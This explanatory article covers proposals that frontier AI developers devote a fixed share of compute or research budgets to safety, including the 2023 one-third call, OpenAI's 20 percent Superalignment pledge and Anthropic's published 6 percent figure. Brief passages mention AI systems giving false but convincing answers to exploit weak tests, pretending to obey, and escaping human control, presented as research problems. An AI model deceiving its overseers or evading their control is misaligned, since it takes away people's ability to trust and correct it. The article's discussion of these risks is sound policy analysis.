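# Proposals that AI developers spend a fixed share of their research resources on safety

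## What a fixed safety share is

A fixed safety share is a set fraction of its resources that an AI developer reserves for making its systems safe. Since 2023, researchers have asked the companies that build the most capable AI models to set aside such a share. The best-known proposal is at least one third of their AI research budgets. Also in 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised 20 percent of its compute. Compute is the processing capacity used to train, test and run models, usually counted in chip-hours.

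The proposals apply to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies do both capability research, which is meant to make models more able, and safety research, which is meant to make them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (trying to get models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluation (testing what a model can and will do) and better ways to monitor models in use. People who want a fixed share think that the balance between capability and safety research is wrong and that the companies will not correct it unprompted.

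### Three uses for the same chips

A frontier developer's chips can serve customers, which means running finished models that answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Engineers call this inference. The chips can also do capability research, which covers training runs and the experiments behind them, or they can do safety research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the split as

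x + s + i = 1,

where x is the share of compute in capability research, s the share in safety research and i the share that serves customers. Every unit goes to exactly one use. A developer that wants to raise s by one point therefore has to take the point from x, and get its better models later, or from i, and turn paying customers away. Gan's starting point for a typical lab, which is an assumption and not a measurement, is 50 percent capability research, 5 percent safety research and 45 percent customers.

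The registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing has no separate line for safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* works through the figures. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of that served paying customers, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier, and free access to Claude took perhaps another $640 million. The remainder, at least $5.9 billion or about two thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

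A developer may spend only a small part of its research compute on the final training runs of the models it releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for those runs. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. Epoch AI based its estimates on reports of OpenAI's total compute expenses and its own calculations of what each released model cost to train. A safety team that asks for more chips is thus competing largely with other people's experiments, which a company can trim a little at a time.

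A developer can buy more chips over a few years, but mostly not over a few months, because developers order capacity long before they use it. Anthropic links its 2026 results to compute it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Extra capacity at short notice usually costs more per unit. Anthropic also reports that customers want more compute than it has, and that it runs what it owns and rents as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so safety researchers have no idle capacity to use. But the sharing has limits. Gan points to a warning in the same filing that Anthropic could end up holding infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

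### The three parts of the fraction

A safety share is the amount of a resource spent on safety, divided by a stated total of the same resource, over a stated period. A percentage means little unless the numerator, denominator and period are all specified.

The size of a safety share depends on its denominator. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, each costing $1 million a year. It uses 50 to serve customers and 50 for safety and other research. It also employs 60 researchers at $500,000 a year each, so its annual research budget is $50 million for compute plus $30 million for salaries. The lab promises "20 percent for safety".

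| Base of the 20 percent | Size of the base | What safety research gets |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 100 units | 20 units |
| Research compute | 50 units | 10 units |
| Research budget | $80 million | $16 million, which buys 16 units and no staff, or 32 researchers and no compute, or some mix |
| Research staff | 60 people | 12 people, with no particular amount of compute |

The first promise gives safety twice as much compute as the second. If customers keep their 50 units, the first leaves 30 units for capability research and the second leaves 40. The gap between the two promises also changes from year to year. Gan collects estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. The same pledge of 20 percent of research compute would therefore have come to about 15 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024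 and about 10 percent in 2025.

The staff version is the hardest to compare with the others, because how much researchers get done depends on how much compute they have. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers cannot find out which of their ideas work without compute, and that there is nothing worth running on the compute without researchers. Tadepalli borrows an equation in which progress in AI software generally is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Nobody has shown that safety research follows this equation. If it did, the 12 safety researchers in the table would get only about 54 percent as much done with 2.5 units of compute as with their proportional 10. A lab could fully meet a staff pledge while giving its safety team far too little compute.

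Compute has become the usual base partly because it is relatively easy to count. Chips are physical objects, and a company can log what runs on them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record every workload in GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip), along with the kind of chip and the kind of work. A new chip does far more computation in an hour than an old one, so someone has to decide how to weight the hours before adding them up.

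The numerator is harder to define, because much research makes a model both safer and more useful. Training it to follow instructions faithfully is one example. Suppose that of the lab's 50 research units, 5 do work that is plainly about safety, 10 do work that serves safety and capability equally, and 35 do pure capability work. The lab's safety share of research compute is 10 percent if it counts the mixed work as capability, 20 percent if it splits that work evenly, and 30 percent if it counts all of it as safety. Switching to a more generous count is the simplest form of relabelling, in which a developer meets a target without doing anything new by counting existing or capability work as safety work. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that most research will be a mixture and that a regulator, who knows less than the company, will find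 it very difficult to draw the line.

There is one published figure to test this against. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* named the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track. According to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. It also cautioned, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that a compute share can understate the effort because some safety research depends more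 on human expertise than on computing power.

So Anthropic gave the 6 percent a numerator, a denominator and a period. It is easy to lose them. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report on the same post, has 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring". That widens the base from research compute to all compute and narrows the numerator from safety work to one branch of it. The difference is not trivial. If between two thirds and 73 percent of Anthropic's compute goes to research and internal use, as the filing suggests, then 6 percent of research compute is only about 4 percent of the whole. (This is a rough conversion, since it sets one week of chip use against six months of spending.)

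One week is also a short period, so a large training run that week would push the safety share down, and a large safety experiment would push it up. Gan notes that Anthropic's figure is based on best-effort labels for that week alone. A yearly average would be fairer, though it would let a lab put off its safety work until late in the year.

The period over which a share is measured matters even more when compute is growing. In Gan's model compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after half a year. Gan treats this rate as a fast case, but Anthropic's spending on compute grew about that fast, quadrupling within a year to reach $5.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the lab with 100 units has 400 after one year and 1,600 after two. Safety research then has 320 units if the promised "20 percent" meant a fifth of whatever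 the lab owns at the time, but only 20 units, or 1.25 percent of the total, if it meant a fifth of what the lab owned on the day of the promise.

### Promises about spending and promises about results

A safety share is a spending pledge, also called an input commitment. It is a promise about the resources a developer will put in, such as "In 2027 we will use at least 20 percent of our research compute for safety research." An outcome commitment is a promise about results or conditions, such as "We will not release a model until outside testers have tried and failed to get instructions for a biological weapon out of it."

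A lab could spend its full 20 percent on unproductive safety work and release a dangerous model without breaking its pledge. Another lab might satisfy the testers after spending almost nothing on safety, either because its model was harmless or because the testers were not very good. The AI Futures Project has proposed both compute shares and direct limits on risk. It regards the shares as imperfect proxies for lower risk, but thinks a direct limit would take longer to prepare and be easier to run badly.

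Whichever kind of promise a developer makes, the people relying on it want to know whether the developer will keep it once it becomes inconvenient. A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes a party for abandoning a promise later, when it would prefer to. For example, a saver might put money in an account that charges a penalty for early withdrawal. The penalty gives the saver a reason to leave the money there when tempted to withdraw it, whatever they intended when they opened the account.

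For an AI developer the sums might look like this. Next year a rival releases a better model, and the lab could gain $40 million by moving its 10 safety units to capability research. If breaking the pledge costs it a bad week in the press, worth perhaps $5 million, the pledge does not bind. A contract under which the lab forfeits $60 million would bind it, provided that somebody notices the breach. If the chance of discovery is only one in two, the expected penalty falls to $30 million and the lab is better off cheating. The forfeit would have to exceed $80 million. So a commitment device needs a penalty larger than the temptation, and it needs a promise clear enough, and records good enough, for outsiders to catch a breach. (How spending pledges and outcome commitments compare on these points is a large question in its own right.)

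Record-keeping is already a practical obstacle to a fixed share. Gan observes that Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", which is sensible for a shared pool but makes its use hard to audit. Anthropic has said it will bring in independent evaluators and let them monitor figures such as its compute split.

### Why developers might spend too little

The case for a fixed share starts with developers' weak incentive to fund safety research. A developer that improves its models wins customers, some of them from rivals, and keeps the revenue. If it finds a way to make models less dangerous, it protects everyone, including rivals who paid nothing and people who have never bought its products, so it bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit.

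This can trap companies that would all prefer to be careful. In a hypothetical example, two labs each have 10 spare units of compute. If a lab uses them for capability, it gains $10 million in new business and takes another $20 million from its rival. If it uses them for safety, it reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt both labs, which is worth $10 million to each. If both choose capability, the business they take from each other cancels out and each gains $10 million. If both choose safety, each gains $20 million. But if only one chooses safety, it loses $10 million overall while its rival gains $40 million. Each lab earns more from capability whatever the other does, so both choose it and gain less than if both had chosen safety. The public also loses the benefit of the safety work, which these figures leave out.

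Game theorists have studied such races for at least a decade, but it is less certain how closely the real industry resembles them. Gan reads Anthropic's filing as a sign of the pressure. The company appears to sell less inference than customers would buy so that it can keep chips for research. Gan infers that it values research compute more than the lost revenue, partly because the research helps it stay ahead of rivals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same document that Anthropic will not slow its development alone, and that it expects to lose to competitors if it fails to automate its own research. Both are outside readings of a text that lawyers wrote for investors, and neither includes an estimate of how much safety research is missing.

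Developers also have selfish reasons to do some safety work. Customers dislike models that misbehave, and a serious accident would hurt the company that caused it. Anthropic says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up. Some safety research also recovers its cost through spillover, meaning gains in capability that result from the safety work. Competition probably discourages safety research most when it has no commercial by-product, especially if its benefits arrive late or go mostly to others. A fixed share is meant to protect that research, but a percentage alone does not, because a developer can meet it entirely with profitable safety research.

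The first of the main proposals and pledges were a 2023 call to spend one third of AI research budgets on safety and OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute. Other developers have made commitments that don't set a fixed share. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the law require minimum shares of compute for safety. Proposals for a ceiling on capability research and for safety shares that change over time followed in November 2026.

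## The 2023 call for one third of AI research budgets

In October 2023, a week before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 24 researchers, including Bengio and Hinton, published a short paper titled *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to "safety and ethical use", which they described as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

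The paper drew attention for its authors, who included Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely about AI's dangers. The other authors included Andrew Yao, China's first Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Most held university posts, four of them in China. A few had ties to industry, including Pieter Abbeel, who was chief scientist of a robotics company, and Gillian Hadfield, who had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023. No executive of a frontier developer signed. Russell told TIME that the group wanted to offer advice "reasonably free of influence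 from vested interests".

In May 2024, the journal *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, with a 25th author, the computer-vision researcher Trevor Darrell. Bengio and colleagues kept the one-third fraction, addressed the same two groups and again made the comparison with capability funding. They also specified that the money should go toward the research problems they list, as well as toward safe and ethical use in general.

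The original paper lists five such problems:

- **Oversight and honesty.** More capable systems are better at exploiting weak tests, for example by producing answers that are false but convincing.
- **Robustness.** AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations or when someone deliberately tries to trip them up.
- **Interpretability.** Developers can test a large model by trial and error but do not understand its inner workings.
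- **Risk evaluations.** Some abilities come to light only during training, or well after release, and developers need to detect the hazardous ones earlier.
- **Emerging challenges.** Future systems might fail in ways that so far exist only in theory, such as pretending to obey.

A later revision added inclusive AI development, meaning ways to reduce bias and account for the values of the many populations AI will affect.

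### How far away one third was

The 2024 version of the paper adds an estimate, absent from the 2023 version, that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. The estimate is based on work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and on a research almanac from the Emerging Technology Observatory. It also appears in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper.

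The estimate of 1 to 3 percent is a share of publications, while the request for one third concerns money, so comparing them does not show that safety funding had to grow at least elevenfold. A count of papers gives the same weight to a theorist's essay and to an experiment that used a million dollars of compute, and it misses work that companies never publish. The estimate does show that safety was a small field in 2023, but it is weak evidence of what any one company was spending.

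Anthropic's 6 percent is closer to the measure used in the 2023 call, though it covers only research compute and not the whole budget. Suppose the same share applied to a lab's entire research budget of $100 million, with $6 million for safety and $94 million for capability. Reaching one third within that budget would mean raising safety spending to about $33 million and cutting capability research by 29 percent. Keeping capability research at $94 million would instead require a budget of $141 million, with $47 million for safety.

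A lab that grows fast enough can meet the target without cutting its capability research. If the budget doubles to $200 million, the lab can give a third to safety and still spend $133 million on capability, 42 percent more than before. If it quadruples, as Anthropic's compute spending recently did within a year, capability spending can nearly triple. But safety research would then have to absorb 22 times as much money in a year, and it is doubtful that enough people could use it well. Hinton seems to have had this shortage in mind in 2023, when he said he had gone public partly to draw "many more creative scientists" into the area.

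### What the sentence leaves open

Neither version of the paper derives the figure of one third. The 2023 version introduces it with "Given the stakes" and argues that the risks are large, that several research problems are unsolved and that safety gets far less than capability. These points support spending more on safety, but choosing one third over one quarter or one half would require some estimate of how much risk each extra dollar removes. According to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* (2023), a policy supplement to the original proposed licensing, registration and the power to audit and pause AI systems. Hadfield called one third "the minimum" in the Oxford press release. The figure is best read as experts' rough judgment of how much the balance should shift.

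The phrase "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities" is harder to interpret, because one third of a budget is not obviously comparable to the rest of it. Let s be the share of the research budget that goes to safety, c the share for capability and o the share for anything else, such as adapting a finished model to a particular customer. The three add up to 1, so when safety gets exactly one third,

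s / c = (1/3) / (2/3 − o).

If a company spends one third of its AI research budget on safety and the rest on capability, safety gets half as much as capability. If a sixth of the budget goes to neither, safety gets two thirds as much. The two are equal only when a full third goes to neither. So "comparable" either means "at least half as much" or rests on the assumption that companies do a great deal of research that advances neither safety nor capability. Because the call is for "at least" one third, a company could also raise its safety spending until it matches its capability spending. The comparison means something different for public funders, since a research council may spend heavily on uses of AI in medicine or climate science and hardly at all on making frontier models more capable.

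"Safety and ethical use" is broad enough that a company could meet the request by relabelling work it would do anyway. A lab with a research budget of $300 million might spend $10 million on interpretability, $15 million on tests for dangerous abilities, $25 million on making its models handle unusual inputs, $30 million on reducing false answers, and $20 million on reducing bias and serving more languages. The total is exactly one third of the budget, and every item fits under a heading in the paper. But customers will pay for reliable, truthful and multilingual models, so the lab would probably have spent $75 million of this anyway. Only the first two items, about 8 percent of the budget, are work that the lab might otherwise have cut because of competition.

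Bengio and colleagues hint at a stricter test when they write that some of the problems on their list are unlikely to go away simply because models become more capable. A company could count only research on those problems, which would exclude much of the work on false answers if better models make fewer mistakes anyway. But the paper does not turn this remark into an accounting rule. A safety share needs a denominator, a numerator and a period over which to measure it. The request specifies the AI research budget as the denominator, describes the numerator loosely and leaves out the period. It also sets no deadline and assigns no one to check the share.

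### One request among several

These gaps matter less because the share was meant to work alongside other measures. The same paper calls on major AI companies to commit immediately to specific safety measures they will take if their systems turn out to have specific dangerous capabilities. These if-then commitments were to cover the period until regulation arrived, and outsiders were to scrutinize them. The paper also calls on governments to register frontier models, protect whistleblowers, require incident reports and get access to advanced systems before release, and to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable future systems.

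Legal liability is the part of this package closest in purpose to the one-third share. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to be legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, and expected this to create "much-needed incentives to invest in safety". A company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to spend on preventing them, and it can decide for itself how much is enough. In principle liability could make a quota unnecessary, but it works poorly for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for, which were the harms that most worried Bengio and colleagues. Frank Hutter, a co-author, similarly argued in the Oxford press release that the right regulation would give industry "economic incentives to shift resources" toward making systems safer.

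The 2024 version puts still more weight on conditions that developers must meet. It calls for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones, and for safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for its use. It also calls for well-funded regulators. The University of Oxford pointed out that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion.

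The *Science* paper says regulators "should require" registration and reporting, but it only "call[s] on" companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Russell described the paper as a demand for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry", yet the one-third share was voluntary for companies.

### From one to one to 30 percent

One third was less than Hinton had wanted a few months before. Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, reported that Hinton and Bengio had both previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one. There is good evidence that Hinton did. In an American television interview on 5 May 2023, he said that "more or less equal resources" should go into making AI more powerful and into keeping it under control (transcript in Bennett and Cuevas, *Godfather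 of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*). The same day he wrote on Twitter that development should continue, with "comparable resources" for making sure it is safe (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). A radio report later that month on Connecticut Public (2023) said he wanted politicians to give "equal time and money" to guardrails, though those are the reporter's words.

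There is little evidence that Bengio called for a one-to-one ratio. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), a statement for a US Senate hearing that July, he asked for major investments in safety "on par with past efforts such as the space program or nuclear technologies". In August, he told a US government advisory committee in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that "massive investments" were necessary, both in open safety research and in classified work on defences against rogue AI. Neither document gives a ratio, and Hemmadi cites no source for attributing one to Bengio, so it is safer to treat one to one as Hinton's position.

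Hinton's May statements may also explain the October paper's puzzling use of "comparable". On a single day he used "comparable" and "more or less equal" for the same idea. The paper uses "comparable" for a fraction that, on the simplest reading, gives safety half as much as capability. Perhaps its 24 authors settled on a lower number than Hinton preferred and kept his adjective, but this is a guess.

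A second group made nearly the same request within days. Scientists from China, North America and Europe had met that October at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. In their statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they urge leading AI developers to commit to spending at least "one third of their AI R&D on AI safety". They also ask government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

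The Ditchley wording is narrower in one respect, because it omits "ethical use". The Chinese text is narrower still, referring to research funds where the English has only "AI R&D", and to AI safety research where the English has only "AI safety". Under the Chinese version, it would be harder for a developer to count the running costs of its content filters as safety spending.

The statement is weak independent support for the number because six of its 19 signatories had also written the October paper. Those six included all four conveners of the meeting, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Hinton did not sign. In *The actual statement*, a reader on the forum LessWrong welcomed the statement as the first time they had seen safety treated as a budget commitment. A newspaper quoted on the same page rounded the share down to 30 percent.

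In June 2024, Hinton proposed a share of companies' computing resources instead of their research budgets. According to BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he wanted companies to spend 20 to 30 percent of those resources on examining how AI might escape human control.

| When | Who | Share | Of what | For what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hinton | About half | Resources for developing AI | Keeping AI under control and limiting bad side effects |
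| October 2023 | 24 authors | At least one third | AI research budget | Safety and ethical use |
| October 2023 | 19 Ditchley signatories | At least one third | AI research (English) or AI research funds (Chinese) | AI safety (English) or AI safety research (Chinese) |
| May 2024 | 25 authors | At least one third | AI research budget | The listed research problems, and safe and ethical use |
| June 2024 | Hinton | 20 to 30 percent | Computing resources | How AI might escape human control |

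Hinton's 2024 range of 20 to 30 percent may be a larger commitment than one third of research budgets. If "computing resources" means everything a company runs, the total includes the chips that serve customers. In the typical lab that Gan assumes, 55 percent of compute goes to research of all kinds, so 20 to 30 percent of the total would be 36 to 55 percent of research compute. Hinton's purpose is also narrower, since work on bias or ordinary reliability would not count as the study of how AI escapes control.

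### How developers and critics responded

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, but it did not commit them to any particular spending. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute came in July, so it was not a response to the October paper.

Those who had called for the spending thought companies were nowhere near the level they wanted. Hadfield complained in May 2024 that AI labs were "spending far less on safety" than on more capable systems. A month later, Hinton told BNN Bloomberg that he did not see firms spending close to the 20 to 30 percent he wanted. Neither gave figures, and very few were available to outsiders.

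Anthropic's later figure of 6 percent is less than a fifth of the one-third share proposed in the paper. Counting half of the mixed work that Anthropic left out would raise that figure to one third only if such work took up about 55 percent of its research compute.

Some critics rejected the urgency behind the request. VentureBeat reported in October 2023 that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, thought current risks did not call for such measures. If he was right, a third of the research budget was far too much. The disagreement was not mainly about timing, since Bengio's Senate testimony included LeCun among those who expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades. Bengio argued for acting early because research and regulation take years, and a superhuman system with a badly specified goal might leave few chances to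 correct the mistake. He acknowledged great uncertainty about the most extreme risks but leaned toward prudence. That is a good argument for starting early, but it does not establish how large the share should be.

Some developers and commentators worried that the paper's licensing plans would protect large companies from small ones, because only large companies could afford a licence. Bengio told TIME that this was "completely false", since only companies building the largest and most capable models would need one. Russell called the objection "utter nonsense on stilts". It applies less to a spending share, because a third of a small budget is a small sum, whereas the paperwork for a licence may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. However, a third of a small lab's budget could be too little to pay for a useful experiment on a frontier model.

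The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus questioned whether companies were the right place for the research. In *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, he quoted the paper's research agenda and argued for an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle-physics centre in Geneva. He wrote that some problems may be too complex for any single lab and not profitable enough to interest companies. Every large technology company was already making some effort on safety, but in his view the sum of those efforts "hasn't yielded all that much". If that is because companies choose unproductive safety research, a quota would fund more of that research.

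The October paper partly answers this objection because it calls on public funders to spend a third too, and the Ditchley statement reserves the public money for academic and non-profit research. Bengio also wanted independent non-profit laboratories to lead the work on defences against rogue AI. He told the Senate that a network of laboratories in several countries, pursuing different lines of research, would probably be more efficient than one central laboratory. But researchers outside the companies generally lack the frontier models and large stocks of chips that some safety experiments require, and a third of a public research budget would buy only a limited amount of either.

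## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI, which had frontier models and chips that outside researchers lacked, promised part of its compute to safety research. This is the only clear case of a frontier developer promising a numerical share for safety. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, announced a new team, Superalignment, that they would lead together. They wrote that OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, meaning the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people.

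Leike and Sutskever thought AI systems far more intelligent than people could arrive within the decade. The usual training methods depend on people judging whether a model has behaved well, and people could not reliably judge such systems. So the team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and run it at scale with "vast amounts of compute". To do this, the team would use AI systems to help people assess other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. This work uses a lot of chips, which is presumably why OpenAI pledged compute and not salaries or staff.

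OpenAI hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years but acknowledged that it might fail. It did guarantee a supply of compute for those four years.

### What the wording left open

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", so the pledge didn't cover compute it secured later. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how much compute it had secured by then, and "secured" could mean only the chips it was already running or also those it had ordered. Developers order chips far in advance, so the difference could be large. If OpenAI had 100 units running and another 100 on order, the pledge would be 20 units under the first reading and 40 under the second.

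People soon dropped the words "to date" when describing the pledge. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike himself tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include everything OpenAI would buy by 2027.

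The schedule was no clearer, even to the people who were supposed to use the chips. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, quoted an insider who said that nobody had ever set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The team did not know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the last. (The "1% or 2%" here is one possible schedule and not a measurement of what the team received.)

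The pledge is confusing partly because "compute" can mean either machines or an amount of computing. If OpenAI promised machines, alignment researchers would have a fifth of the 2023 chips for four years. If it promised an amount of computing, such as a fifth of what those chips could do in one year, that amount would have to last the researchers all four years.

Leike and Sutskever also did not write down who would decide which work counted toward the pledge, who would hand over the chips, whether OpenAI would publish its progress, or what would happen if it fell short.

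### A fixed stock in a growing fleet

How much these readings differ depends on how fast OpenAI's total compute grows. In April 2025 Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers was growing about 2.5-fold a year. As an illustration, if OpenAI's fleet of chips grew at that rate from 100 units in the first year of the pledge, it would have 250 units in the second year, 625 in the third and about 1,560 in the fourth. The table shows how much of the whole fleet would then go to superintelligence alignment.

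| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has that year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, in use every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, spread at 5 units a year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, mostly in the last year (2, 2, 2, then 14 units) | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

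Alignment would get about 508 units over the four years under the most generous reading and 20 under the least generous, a 25-fold difference. The most generous reading fits the wording least well because it ignores "to date". If alignment researchers kept a fifth of the 2023 machines throughout, their share of the fleet would start very large and fall to about 3 percent by the third year. That is less than the roughly 4 percent of all its compute that Anthropic appears to have used for safety in its sample week, though the two companies' definitions may differ.

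OpenAI's fleet may have grown faster or slower than the leading supercomputers. If it grew fourfold a year, as in Gan's model, a fifth of the 2023 machines would be only 0.3 percent of the fleet in the fourth year. Better software partly makes up for this by letting researchers do more with the same chips than they could in 2023.

However, safety researchers need to study the newest models, which grow as the company's total compute grows. Suppose that training one frontier model takes 5 percent of a year's compute, which is 5 units in the first year and 78 in the fourth. With 20 units a year, a safety team could train a misaligned model at full scale four times in the first year, but would have enough compute for only a quarter of one training run in the fourth. The team could often use less compute by giving an existing model some extra training, but it would have to ask another team for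 the model.

A team might sensibly use little compute at first and a great deal at the end, because the plan was to build an automated researcher and only then run it at scale. AI systems now do much of OpenAI's research. By mid-August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, although over half of their longer successful tasks had needed a person to step in. But a pledge of a fixed amount of compute suits this plan badly. Even if OpenAI saved 14 of the 20 units for the fourth year, those 14 would be less than 1 percent of its fleet when the automated researchers were ready to use them.

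### What the team received

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned the remaining members.

A few days later Kahn reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI had not set the promised chips aside. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published research, including experiments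 in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

Leike is the only one of these critics who spoke under his own name. In posts on X after he resigned, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not say what share the team received, so his posts support the claim of a shortage but not the claim about 20 percent.

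That claim rests on anonymous sources, who may have been unhappy with the company, and any research team would like more chips. But all six sources agreed on the main point, and they had a good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company, and Kahn writes that some of his sources feared this. (Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it.) OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The team therefore very likely got much less than a fifth of the 2023 stock of compute, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much less.

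The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days after the staff rebelled. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute depended on the standing of one executive, and a binding promise would have protected the team when it lost him.

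OpenAI's leaders may have doubted that so small a team could use so many chips. Epoch AI's and Gan's figures imply that the company spent a total of about $6.7 billion on compute in 2024. A fifth of that is $1.3 billion, or more than $50 million for each of 25 researchers. But that amount assumes the most generous reading of the pledge, and doubts about the team's size don't explain the refused requests, since the team evidently had uses for more compute than it was getting.

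Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at the company, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after it disbanded two safety teams, Courthouse News reported. According to the Piedmont Exedra, she learned at the end of 2024 that Superalignment was one of the teams to close. However, Fortune had reported that team's closure in May, and its report is better evidence for the date because it was written at the time. Under cross-examination, Campbell acknowledged that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products. Her testimony suggests that safety researchers were competing with product development for compute, but it does not establish how much they had.

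### The pledge in 2024

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike within days, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to control future ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they also wrote that they did not yet know when they would reach their "safety bar for releases" and that it was fine if this delayed a release. Leike had complained about resources, but this part of the reply was a condition for releasing models, which is closer to an outcome commitment than to a spending pledge.

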